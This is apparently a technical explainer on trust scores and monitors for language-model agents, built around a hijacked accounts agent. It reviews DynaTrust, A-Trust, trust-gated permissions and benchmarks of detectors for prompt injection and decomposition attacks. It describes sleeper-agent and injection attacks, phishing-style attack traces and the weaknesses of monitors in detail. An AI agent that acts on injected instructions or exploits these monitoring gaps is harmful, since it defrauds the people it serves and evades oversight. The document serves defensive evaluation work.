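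Marti and colleagues simulated 50 devices, of which up to 40% dropped data. The two programs increased the amount of data delivered by 17% when the devices moved moderately and by 27% when they moved constantly. With constant movement and no misbehaving devices, the watchdog made about 111 false reports per run of 200 simulated seconds. These hardly affected delivery, partly because the accused devices were often out of range or in crowded areas, where avoiding them did no harm. But if a company has only one accounts agent, a false report about it could stop all the company's payments.

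Marti and colleagues wanted wrongly accused devices to regain their ratings over time, but their simulations were too short to include this. Scoring systems for language-model agents have the same two parts, and their designers also have to decide how quickly a score should fall and recover.

### A smoothed score

One simple rule takes a weighted average of the old score and the latest result. Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, uses it in a system that selects which of 20 agents should work on each query:

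*T*(*t* + 1) = λ*T*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(*S* − *R*)

Here *T*(*t*) is the agent's score at round *t*, and *S* measures how well the agent followed its rules in that round. *R* is a penalty for hallucinations, unsafe tool use, data leaks and susceptibility to malicious instructions. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the old score counts. The software keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the accounts agent has a score of 1 and then fails every round, with *S* − *R* = 0. After *n* rounds its score is λⁿ. With λ = 0.9, the score falls to 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48, so it takes seven rounds to drop below 0.5. With λ = 0.5, it takes two. If the agent makes one fraudulent payment per round and the company restricts it below 0.5, the agent makes five more fraudulent payments with λ = 0.9 than with λ = 0.5.

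The faster score also drops to 0.5 after a single false flag. It then rises towards 1 but never quite reaches it, so a second false flag, even months later, would take it just below 0.5. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, an honest agent would get its second false flag after about 100 runs on average.

A severe violation can make *S* − *R* negative, which makes the slower score fall faster. If *S* − *R* is −1 each round, a score with λ = 0.9 drops from 1 to 0.80, 0.62 and then 0.46, falling below 0.5 in three rounds.

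Jamshidi tested the system on 500 queries, half of them adversarial, but does not report the value of λ. Average trust across the runs was 0.406 and the lowest was 0.400, so trust reached 0.5 in at most about 6% of runs. The experiment therefore shows little about how quickly the score falls when an agent turns harmful.

The system usually selected about four agents, and its answers were as accurate as when all 20 took part (84.2% against 84.0%). Its decision score correlated with trust at 0.982, but the score is computed partly from trust, so this is weak evidence that trusted agents gave better answers. Jamshidi does not report how many attacks succeeded or how often the system wrongly excluded an honest agent.

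### A score that counts good and bad rounds

Another rule counts the evidence on each side. Jøsang and Ismail presented this approach for electronic commerce in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). Its score is:

*T* = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

An agent with no history scores 1/2. After 100 good rounds it scores 101/102, or 0.99. If it then fails every round, its score takes 100 rounds to fall to 0.5 and drops below that on the 101st. A long clean record therefore keeps a newly hijacked agent's score high for far too long.

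Two remedies are common. The software can discount old evidence, for instance by multiplying the counts of good and bad rounds by 0.9 before adding each new result. The good count then levels off at 10, however long the agent has worked, and seven bad rounds in a row take the score below 0.5. Alternatively, the software can give bad rounds more weight. If each counts as ten, 11 bad rounds after 100 good ones take the score below 0.5.

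| Rule, for an agent with a long clean record | Failed rounds until below 0.5 | Score after one false flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smoothed, λ = 0.9 | 7 | 0.90 |
| Smoothed, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Beta, 100 good rounds | 101 | 0.98 |
| Beta, old counts multiplied by 0.9 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Beta, 100 good rounds, bad rounds count as ten | 11 | 0.90 |

Scoring rules that react quickly to a hijacked agent also react strongly to a false flag, because the formula treats true and false flags the same way. The score can distinguish a hijacked agent from an honest one only by how often the detector flags each.

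That works well when the harm continues. Suppose a detector flags 80% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones, with independent errors, and the company restricts any agent flagged at least twice in five runs. It would restrict a continuously hijacked agent 99% of the time and an honest agent 0.4% of the time. But if the email from the furniture supplier hijacks the agent for a single run, the detector can flag that run only once, which leaves the agent with the same record as an honest agent with one false alarm.

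### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a beta score to sleeper agents, which behave normally until a particular trigger makes them harmful. The system has four stages.

1. **Graph.** The software represents each agent as a point and each permitted line of communication as a link. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.

2. **Audit.** A small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. It lets clearly harmless instructions through and sends the rest to a jury of other agents, chosen for relevant expertise and high trust. Each juror gives a risk score and a confidence. A risk above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful, with a weight equal to the juror's trust times its confidence.

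3. **Trust update.** The software adds the result to the sender's good or bad count, and one bad result counts for much more than one good one. Both count for more in critical tasks, such as writing code.

4. **Isolation and replacement.** If an agent's score falls below 0.3, the software creates a copy with the same role but none of the original's memory. It connects the copy to the other agents and cuts all the original's links.

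The audit weights each juror's vote by trust multiplied by confidence, so one juror can outvote two. Suppose a juror with trust 0.9 and confidence 0.9 votes that an instruction is harmful. That vote has a weight of 0.81. Two others disagree, one with trust 0.8 and confidence 0.5, the other with trust 0.5 and confidence 0.8. Their votes have a weight of 0.40 each, so the single juror holds just over half the total weight.

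Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks in four multi-agent frameworks, each with five language models. It blocked an average of 92.4% of the attacks that the agents' own models had not refused. An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7%. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks, and the agents completed 84.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.4% without a defence. A stricter version that isolated an agent after any failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks, but it flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks and reduced completion to 66.5%.

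They also ran the system with parts removed. The averages over the twenty combinations of framework and model show how much the trust history adds:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small screening model only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| Both, without trust history | 80% | 7% |
| Full system | 92% | 2% |

This is the best evidence here that a trust score can improve on single verdicts, because using the history reduced both kinds of error. But the sleeper agents in the experiment attacked repeatedly, so the history could include earlier attacks.

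Isolation was still slow. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper agent's score fell at turns 7 and 34, partly recovered, and did not fall below 0.3 until turn 69. The audit can block individual instructions before then, but any it misses are carried out. The formula never discounts old evidence, so an agent with a longer clean record would take longer to isolate. If one bad result counts as much as ten good ones, it takes three bad results to bring a beta score below 0.3 after 10 good rounds, and 24 after 100.

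Li and colleagues do not report how many honest agents the system isolated. The 2.2% figure refers to harmless tasks that it flagged, and an agent may lose its links only after several flags. The researchers acknowledge that malicious jurors could support one another and that the audits add delay, which they did not measure.

Replacing the accounts agent would remove the fraudulent email from its memory. As with a restart, though, the company would first have to quarantine the email in the mailbox and any false note in the supplier's file.

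### Scoring messages from a model's attention

DynaTrust uses language models to evaluate each instruction. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how a model processes the message. Its method, A-Trust, uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of a text influences the model's processing of another part. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in components called attention heads.

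A-Trust gives a message and its context to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and records how strongly each of the model's 32 attention heads attends to the message, averaged over the model's layers. Six simple classifiers convert these 32 numbers into probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. He et al. trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message has only one of these faults. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the software discards the message.

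The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes an agent after flagging more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. With one message per query, that means at least 17 flags.

On four sets of questions and programming tasks, A-Trust detected 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages in runs without an attack. The agent-level rule identified every malicious agent and removed no honest ones. Wrongful removals should be rare, because an honest agent with about 10% of its messages wrongly flagged would almost never collect 17 flags in 20 messages, unless the errors had a common cause. The same high limit makes the rule unsuitable for catching agents that do harm only occasionally.

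The results for physics questions, with four agents connected in a chain, show how much harm remained:

| Measure | No defence | Discard flagged messages | Also remove agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks refused, when an attacker alters messages to cause refusals | 92.5% | 14.1% | 2.5% |
| Wrong answers, when an attacker gives one agent a malicious role | 69.3% | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| Wrong answers, no attack | 41.7% | 43.8% | 43.8% |

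The agents got many physics questions wrong even without an attack, so the middle row overstates the attack's effect. Removing the malicious agent still left the error rate 5.8 percentage points above that of the defended system without an attack. Part of that gap may come from the first 20 queries, before removal could begin. Across all tests without attacks, A-Trust raised the error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 points, although the paper's text puts the loss below 2%.

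A-Trust takes about 0.4 seconds per message, compared with 11.7 seconds for prompting a large model to rate the same qualities. The agents can run on a different model from the one that supplies the attention weights. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, the small Llama model still detected about 79% to 89% of malicious messages.

In the accounts agent's case, a message claiming that the furniture supplier confirmed its new bank details can be relevant, clear, logical and well written but still false. The classifier for false statements was the weakest of the six. At its chosen threshold, it caught 91% of factual violations but also flagged 33% of other messages. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a model with web search, but a web search can't confirm whether a supplier phoned the accounts department. They discuss attackers who know about the system but did not test it against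 them.

### Turning a score into permissions

Isolating an agent is a drastic response, and a company can often withdraw only the permissions that would do the most damage. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose a rule that recalculates an agent's permissions after every step. With invented thresholds, it could work like this for an accounts agent whose overall score has fallen to 0.75:

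| Permission | Minimum score | Result at 0.75 |
|---|---:|---|
| Search the mailbox and look up invoices | 0.30 | Keep |
| Prepare a payment to an account on file | 0.70 | Keep |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | 0.90 | Withdraw |

The software grants each permission through a short-lived token, a digital pass that expires unless renewed. When the score falls below the minimum for a permission, the software withdraws that permission's token and leaves the others in place.

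The overall score combines five trust scores: how reliable the agent's claims are, how it behaves, whether it keeps to its role, whether it is accountable to other agents, and whether it follows the organisation's rules. Each is a beta score that discounts old evidence and counts a failed check more heavily than a passed one. A permission can also require a minimum on one of the five scores. For example, editing bank details might require a high score for reliable claims, whatever the overall score.

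An agent can be polite and cooperative while its claims are false. To prevent good behaviour from hiding this, Nipu and colleagues reduce every score that depends on a weaker one:

effective trust = *T* × (1 − *C*(1 − *T*ₖ))

Here *T*ₖ is the score that the adjusted score depends on, and *C*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the dependence. If behaviour depends on reliable claims with *C* = 0.5, an agent that scores 0.9 for behaviour and 0.2 for reliable claims has an effective trust for behaviour of 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54. If a score has several dependencies, the software multiplies it by one such factor for each.

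It then combines the effective scores with a type of average that stays close to the lowest:

Φ = (Σ α*ᵢ* *Tᵢ*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *Tᵢ* is an effective score, α*ᵢ* is its weight and *p* is negative. The ordinary average of 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.55, while this formula with equal weights and *p* = −6 gives about 0.22. The weights change over time to give more weight to the kind of trust responsible for most of the recent failures.

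Nipu and colleagues prove that good behaviour cannot compensate for unreliable claims. If every other score depends on the reliability of the agent's claims, and the agent scores at most δ for reliability, it loses every permission whose minimum is above κδ, where κ is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/*p*. With five equal weights and *p* = −6, κ is about 1.31. An agent that scores 0.2 for reliability therefore loses every permission with a minimum above 0.26, even if its behaviour score is perfect.

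The proof assumes that each of the five scores comes from a check that can detect the relevant failure. If the accounts agent reports a false confirmation and the check accepts it, the agent's score for reliable claims rises. The theorem then gives no protection, because it applies only when this score is low.

The experiment was a numerical simulation of one agent, with random numbers in place of a language model and its checks. The agent passed about 90% of its checks until step 80. After that, it passed 30% of the checks on its claims, while its behaviour stayed good. The rule withdrew a high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later, over 400 repetitions. The study also calculated the overall score for 20,000 random sets of values and found no violation of the proven bounds, which confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real agents.

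The fast reaction probably depended on a strict threshold. With the simulation's settings, three steps would lower the score for reliable claims only from about 0.75 to 0.68. The overall score must therefore have been just above the 0.55 threshold before the agent failed, so a few unlucky checks could also push an honest agent below it. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often honest agents lost the permission, and they did not measure the success of any real attack.

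### Agents without a record

DynaTrust gives new agents a trust score of 1, while the pathrater and the basic beta score start them at 0.5. In DynaTrust's case study, the replacement agent had a score of about 0.95 within three turns, long before anyone could know whether it was reliable.

Jamshidi's system multiplies a new agent's score by a factor that grows with experience:

corrected score = *T* × (1 − e^(−*n*/*s*))

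Here *n* is the number of rounds so far and *s* is a constant the builder chooses. With *s* = 10 and *T* = 0.9, the corrected score is 0.35 after 5 rounds and 0.86 after 30.

The counts behind a beta score also show how much evidence supports it. An agent with no history and an agent with 10 good and 10 bad rounds both score 0.5, but the model's 95% range for true reliability is 0.03 to 0.98 for the first and about 0.30 to 0.70 for the second. A permission rule could use the lower end of this range, so that a new accounts agent could not prepare payments until it had built up a good record.

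A similar problem arises when the company replaces the language model behind an existing agent. The agent keeps its name and score, but its record comes from the old model. It is safer to treat the agent as partly new, for example by shrinking both of its counts, and to test it on past cases before restoring its permissions. The company should also tie the record to the agent's role and configuration, so that nobody can erase a bad record by registering the agent again.

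### Errors from the detector

A trust score records how often an agent passes its checks, which is different from how often it behaves well. Nipu and colleagues derive the level at which a beta score settles if it discounts old evidence and counts each failed check as ω passed ones:

*T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

ρ is the share of checks that the agent passes. Suppose an honest accounts agent passes only 90% because the detector has a 10% false-positive rate. Its trust score settles at 0.90 with ω = 1, 0.75 with ω = 3, and 0.47 with ω = 10. A company that restricts agents below 0.5 would therefore eventually restrict this honest agent under the heaviest penalty, ω = 10. The company has to set the penalty to suit the detector's false-positive rate, and reset it if that rate changes.

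Missed detections raise the score in the same way. If a detector catches only 30% of an agent's harmful runs, a permanently hijacked agent passes 70% of its checks, and its score settles at 0.70 with ω = 1. A kind of fraud that the detector never catches would leave the score at its maximum.

An agent's trust score also depends on the mix of work it does. An agent that sets up new suppliers will trigger more false alarms about unfamiliar bank accounts than one that pays the same ten suppliers every week, so its score would be lower even if both were equally reliable. One remedy is to compare each agent's rate of flags with the usual rate for the same kind of work.

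Errors can also reinforce themselves. If the software monitors low-scoring agents more strictly, it will flag more of their harmless runs, which lowers their scores further. DynaTrust has a related risk, because a juror that is falsely flagged loses voting weight in later audits. A company can limit both effects by making lasting changes to a score only after a person has reviewed the alert. An unreviewed alert could still block the call that triggered it, or suspend one permission for a few hours.

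### One score for several tasks

The accounts agent could do one job well and another badly. Suppose it has completed 980 mailbox searches without a problem and made 20 edits to bank details, 10 of them wrong. Its beta score for all this work is 991/1,002, or 0.99, but its score for the edits alone is 11/22, or 0.50. A company that used the overall score would let the agent keep editing bank details.

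The published systems address this only in part. Jamshidi's system uses different measures of compliance for agents with different roles, but still gives each agent one score. DynaTrust gives more weight to critical tasks, so a bad edit could count for more than a bad search, but hundreds of good searches could still outweigh the bad edit. A-Trust and Trust-Gated Capability Control keep several scores per agent, but each score covers a kind of failure, such as false claims or bad conduct, rather than a kind of work.

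A separate score for each sensitive tool would be more informative, but each score would rest on less evidence. If the agent edits bank details twice a month, it needs ten months to collect 20 results. For such rare, high-stakes actions, the trust score is better used only to add restrictions. An agent with a low score could need an employee's approval for every payment, but even a score of 0.99 should not exempt a payment from the check on its account number.

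## Measuring false alarms and missed attacks

A company that restricts an agent because of a low trust score, or blocks a payment because of one alert, needs to know how often the monitor is wrong. The error rate depends partly on the company's own emails, tools and staff, so the company has to test the monitor on runs whose outcome it already knows.

### Building the test set

For the accounts agent, the builder can set up a copy of the accounting system with a simulated bank, then run the agent on the furniture supplier's email and on variations of it. The test needs four kinds of run:

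| Run | What happens | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The agent reads the fraudulent email and changes the supplier's account number | Alert |
| Matched harmless | The supplier really changes banks, an employee confirms this by phone, and the agent makes the approved edit | No alert |
| Refusal | The agent reads the fraudulent email, ignores the instruction and pays the account on file | No alert |
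| Ordinary | The agent does its usual work, including audits, refunds and new suppliers | No alert |

The matched harmless runs are necessary because a monitor could otherwise score well by treating every change of account as fraud. The refusals are there to catch a monitor that reacts only to the email and ignores what the agent does. The company may still want to know that a fraudulent email arrived, but staff who are told about it through an alert about the agent will look for a payment that never happened.

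Labels should come from the system's state where possible. If the account number in the test database has changed and nobody approved it, the run is harmful, whatever the agent wrote. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) labels tool results in a similar way. Liu replayed the correct calls for each task without a language model, once in a clean environment and once with an attack planted in it, and labelled every result that differed as injected. Searching for the attack's text would have missed some cases, because the software breaks long lines differently when it formats a result.

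A test needs varied attacks to show how many kinds a monitor can catch. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a two-stage monitor on 10,007 calls that ran commands on a computer, but the malicious calls all contained the same payload. The detection rate therefore measures only how consistently the monitor recognised that one attack in different conversations.

Variety matters at least as much among the harmless runs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a statistical detector that seemed to separate attacked and normal behaviour fairly well on held-out data, but had a false-positive rate of 92% on realistically diverse inputs. Comparing each response only with normal responses to the same test prompt reduced the rate to 30%, and the detector still caught every strong attack.

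### How many runs, and where to set the threshold

If a monitor has a false-positive rate of *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarm in *n* independent harmless runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. A test of 300 harmless runs without a false alarm is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, and it takes about 3,000 such runs to make a rate above 0.1% unlikely. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes access control for web applications, reports no false positives in 1,732 requests and an upper limit of 0.22% on the false-positive rate. With 100,000 harmless runs a day, that rate would still mean 220 false alerts a day.

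Harmful runs are harder to collect. If a monitor misses 10 of 100, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. The uncertainty is greater if the 100 runs repeat one fraud with different supplier names, because the monitor will tend to catch or miss them together.

The builder should choose the threshold on one set of runs and measure the error rates on another, because trying many thresholds on the test runs and reporting the best one makes the monitor look better than it is. To aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the builder can set the threshold at the score that only ten of 10,000 harmless runs exceed. This threshold depends on ten unusual runs, so the rate on new runs could easily be 0.05% or 0.2%. The two sets should also contain different tasks, since Zavrak's results suggest that a detector can learn to recognise a task instead of an attack.

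### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and attackers manipulate 10 of those runs. A monitor with 90% recall catches 9. If it also flags 1% of the other 99,990 runs, reviewers receive about 1,000 false alerts a day.

| False-positive rate per run | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time at five minutes per alert |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
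| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. For half of the alerts to be correct, *f* would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm in roughly 11,000 harmless runs. Improving recall from 90% to 100% would add only one correct alert a day, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 900 false ones. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about conventional security monitoring in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

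Papers often summarise a detector with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 94% on a test in which half the runs are harmful, but only 1.8% on the company's traffic. Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 84.1% for StepGuard's verdicts on single steps and 83.3% on whole runs, but a company can't work out StepGuard's false-positive rate from either figure.

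Missed attacks are also hard to measure on live traffic. The monitor in this example misses one manipulated run a day, among about 99,000 runs that it doesn't flag. If reviewers checked 1,000 of those at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it. So the company can measure false alarms on ordinary work, but it needs planted attacks to estimate recall.

### From one check to a whole run

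A false-positive rate of 1% per check already gave about an 18% chance of a false flag over twenty independent checks. Over 50, the chance is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

If each check has a 1% false alarm rate, a run has 50 checks, and errors are independent, about 39,500 of 100,000 runs a day would be falsely flagged. Keeping the rate per run at 1% would require a rate per check of about 0.02%. If errors aren't independent, a 1% rate per check could mean anything from 1% of runs falsely flagged, if every check in those runs goes wrong, to 50%, if no run has more than one false alarm.

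Liu measured the rates of false alarms and missed attacks for detectors that screen tool results for hidden instructions. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of harmless results from AgentDojo, and 69.1% of the tasks had at least one harmless result flagged. The tasks had about 3.5 results each, so if the errors were independent, about 71% of tasks would have been affected. Many of the flagged results were trivial. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest suspicion score to a message confirming a password update.

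More checks also give a monitor more chances to catch an attack. If it has a 50% chance of catching each harmful step and its errors are independent, it will catch at least one harmful step in 87.5% of runs with three such steps. But if the first step sends money to the attacker, catching only the third doesn't prevent the loss. Recall measured over whole runs counts an early catch and a late one equally as successes.

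### A benchmark that scores the timing of alerts

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures whether a monitor raises an alert and when it raises the first one. The benchmark covers prompt injection as well as decomposition attacks, in which a malicious user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent.

| Traces | Number | Class |
|---|---:|---|
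| Agent completes a decomposition attack | 582 | Harmful |
| The same attacks, mixed with harmless requests | 582 | Harmful |
| Ordinary tasks with several steps | 583 | Harmless |
| Agent begins a decomposition attack, then refuses | 1,644 | Harmless |
| Agent follows an injected instruction | 1,881 | Harmful |
| Agent ignores the injected instruction and finishes the user's task | 947 | Harmless |

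The benchmark measures the harm window in messages, from when the agent first commits to a harmful action to when it carries out the overall goal. One trace has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it to a company's staff at message 25. It then collects their passwords and uses them to log in. At message 67 it commits to emailing the company's financial data to the attacker, and it sends the email at message 68. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alert at message 14 counts as early, because drafting the email hasn't harmed anyone, and an alert at message 71 is too late.

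The window is usually much shorter, with a median length of ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for injections, where the agent typically announces the action and then makes the call. The benchmark's timing metric is the share of harmful traces in which the monitor's first alert falls inside the window.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used prompted general language models, and three used models trained as safety filters. Each prompted monitor gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10, and a trace's overall score was the highest score it received.

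### What the monitors could distinguish

The benchmark reports the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To compute it, every harmful trace is paired with every harmless one, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the harmful trace scores higher, with ties counting as half. If three harmful traces score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 6 and 2, the harmful trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

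AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even when no threshold is usable. Suppose every harmful trace gets the top score of 10, but so do 5% of the harmless ones. The AUC is 0.975, yet the monitor can't catch any harmful traces without also flagging 5% of the harmless ones.

The results below come from monitors running on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Recall and the share flagged within the harm window are the best values each monitor could reach while flagging at most 10% of harmless traces.

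| What the monitor judges | AUC, decomposition | Recall | In window | AUC, injection | Recall | In window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's action, from the current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The intent of the tasks, from the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| The agent's action, from the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
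| Suspicious quotes that another call to the model selected | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judged the conversation's intent did best on decomposition attacks but was close to chance on injections. Every injection trace contains the injected instruction, including the harmless traces in which the agent ignores it. The monitor gave 63% of those harmless traces the highest possible score, so it could not meet the 10% limit on false alarms. It would probably have looked excellent if the harmless traces had contained no hostile text, so tests should include traces in which the agent refuses an injected instruction.

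Changing what a monitor judges largely fixed the problem. Pramod and colleagues modified another prompt, which had rated the content reaching the agent, to include the agent's own messages and rate its latest action. The AUC on injections rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4 and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba. For the accounts agent, this supports having the monitor judge whether the edit to the supplier's record is harmful rather than whether the mailbox contains anything suspicious.

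The trained safety filters also did worse on injections than on decomposition attacks. The AUC of Meta's Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.913 to 0.803, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Their categories describe harmful content, and none describes an agent acting on an instruction its user never gave.

Small models were weaker at this task. Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters flagged 26%, 77% and 94% of injections within the window when they judged the agent's action from the whole conversation. Asking a monitor to reason at length helped much less than using a larger model. With Qwen3.6, it produced 38 to 113 times as much output across four prompts and slightly lowered the AUC each time.

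### Early, late and missed alerts

Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds in the results above on the same harmless traces that they used to measure the false-positive rate. They also ran a stricter test, fixing each threshold on 58 separate harmless traces and aiming for a false-positive rate of 10%. The outcomes for decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 were:

| What the monitor judges | Harmless traces flagged | In window | Early | Late | Never flagged |
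|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious quotes | 8.0% | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Action, current message alone | 8.6% | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Action, whole conversation | 13.0% | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Intent, whole conversation | 8.0% | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

Fixing the threshold beforehand hardly changed the recall of the monitor that judged actions from the whole conversation, but it lowered the monitor's timing score from 43.3% to 21.4%. The monitor's false-positive rate also exceeded the target. With Qwen3.6, the same procedure gave one monitor a false-positive rate of only 1.3%, but it missed 46% of the attacks. Fifty-eight traces are too few to set a threshold reliably.

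Nearly all the badly timed alerts came too early, and some of those would be useful in practice. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alerts and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting the phishing message. Two concerned actions that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no apparent basis. The metric also partly explains the low scores of the monitor that judged intent. This monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent committed to it, and moving those alerts to the agent's next message raised its best timing score from 16.6% to 41.0%.

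The drawback of early alerts is clearer in the traces where the agent refuses, each of which is identical to a harmful trace up to the refusal. When the agent refused at its first chance to do something harmful, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these traces on most models, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless work. The monitor that judged intent flagged 82% to 99% on the models with a usable threshold. It usually rated the refusal itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a message that declines to help with fraud mentions fraud.

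A company might want to know about a user who asks for something harmful, even if the agent declines. But alerts about refused requests use up review time without preventing any damage. If many suppliers' emails contain injected instructions and the accounts agent ignores nearly all of them, refusals could account for most of the alerts.

### The 10% limit and the simulated traces

A 10% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alerts in 100,000 runs. Most of the monitors had a usable threshold at that limit. Pramod and colleagues also tried 2%, a limit used in earlier research on monitoring untrusted AI models. With Gemma 4, they tested three main monitors on two kinds of attack, and five of the six combinations had no threshold that met the 2% limit because too many harmless traces scored close to the maximum. The recall figures therefore give little idea of what these monitors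 could catch at the 0.1% false-positive rate that a busy company might need. The monitors could be more useful as a first stage, followed by another check that removes most of the false alarms.

The traces are also largely artificial. The decomposition traces begin with published lists of requests and the injection traces with recorded AgentDojo runs, but Gemma 4 wrote the rest, including the results of every tool call, without running any tools. Gemma 4 was also given the attacker's goal, so it could have left clues that a real run wouldn't contain.

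Pramod and colleagues looked for such clues by regenerating 50 harmful traces without showing the goal. The AUC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. The main pattern also held with monitors from other model families, so Gemma 4 recognising its own writing doesn't fully explain it. But real tool results contain broken pages, missing fields and long irrelevant passages, and the benchmark can't measure how well monitors handle them.

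In decomposition attacks, the start of the harm window also depends on a model's judgement. Claude Opus 5 labelled the message where the window starts, and a model from another company chose the same message in 27 of 40 traces. Accepting alerts up to four messages before that point raised five monitors' timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points but did not change their ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

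The study also found a fault that others testing monitors could run into. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 reached its output limit while still reasoning, before it gave a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. One monitor's AUC on decomposition attacks fell from 0.967 to 0.500, so the fault made it look no better than chance. The number of distinct scores it produced also fell, from 303 to 10, and a builder can check that number without knowing which runs are harmful.

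### The same detector on different tests

A detector that does well on one test may not do well on another. Liu compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors on AgentDojo, on τ-bench with attacks added, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with inserted instructions. For each test, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless inputs. This favoured the detectors slightly, because Liu used the same inputs to set the thresholds and to measure the results.

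| Detector | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 when two rankings are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For rankings by attacks caught, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For rankings by false-positive rate at the detectors' default thresholds, it was 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. A detector that raises many false alarms on one agent's tool results is thus likely to do so on another's, but the share of attacks it catches is much less predictable.

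Training data explains some of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. These included none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but the test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attacks that Liu added to τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks inside tool results and 55.8% of the ones that weren't in its training data, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the text around it was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

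Some detectors are more consistent across different sets of attacks. The five general approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on AgentDojo and 71.8% of those in STAC, a collection of attacks built from chains of tool calls. The rules are triggered by types of action, such as payments and deletions, so detection depends less on how an attack is worded.

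### Published error rates

The table lists detectors from this and earlier sections with published figures for both false alarms and missed attacks. Google and Snowflake are absent because neither has published both figures for its service.

| Detector | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed | Unit | Test set | Measured by |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Claude Code classifier, two stages | 0.4% | 17% | Tool call | 10,000 real calls and 52 real unauthorised actions | Anthropic |
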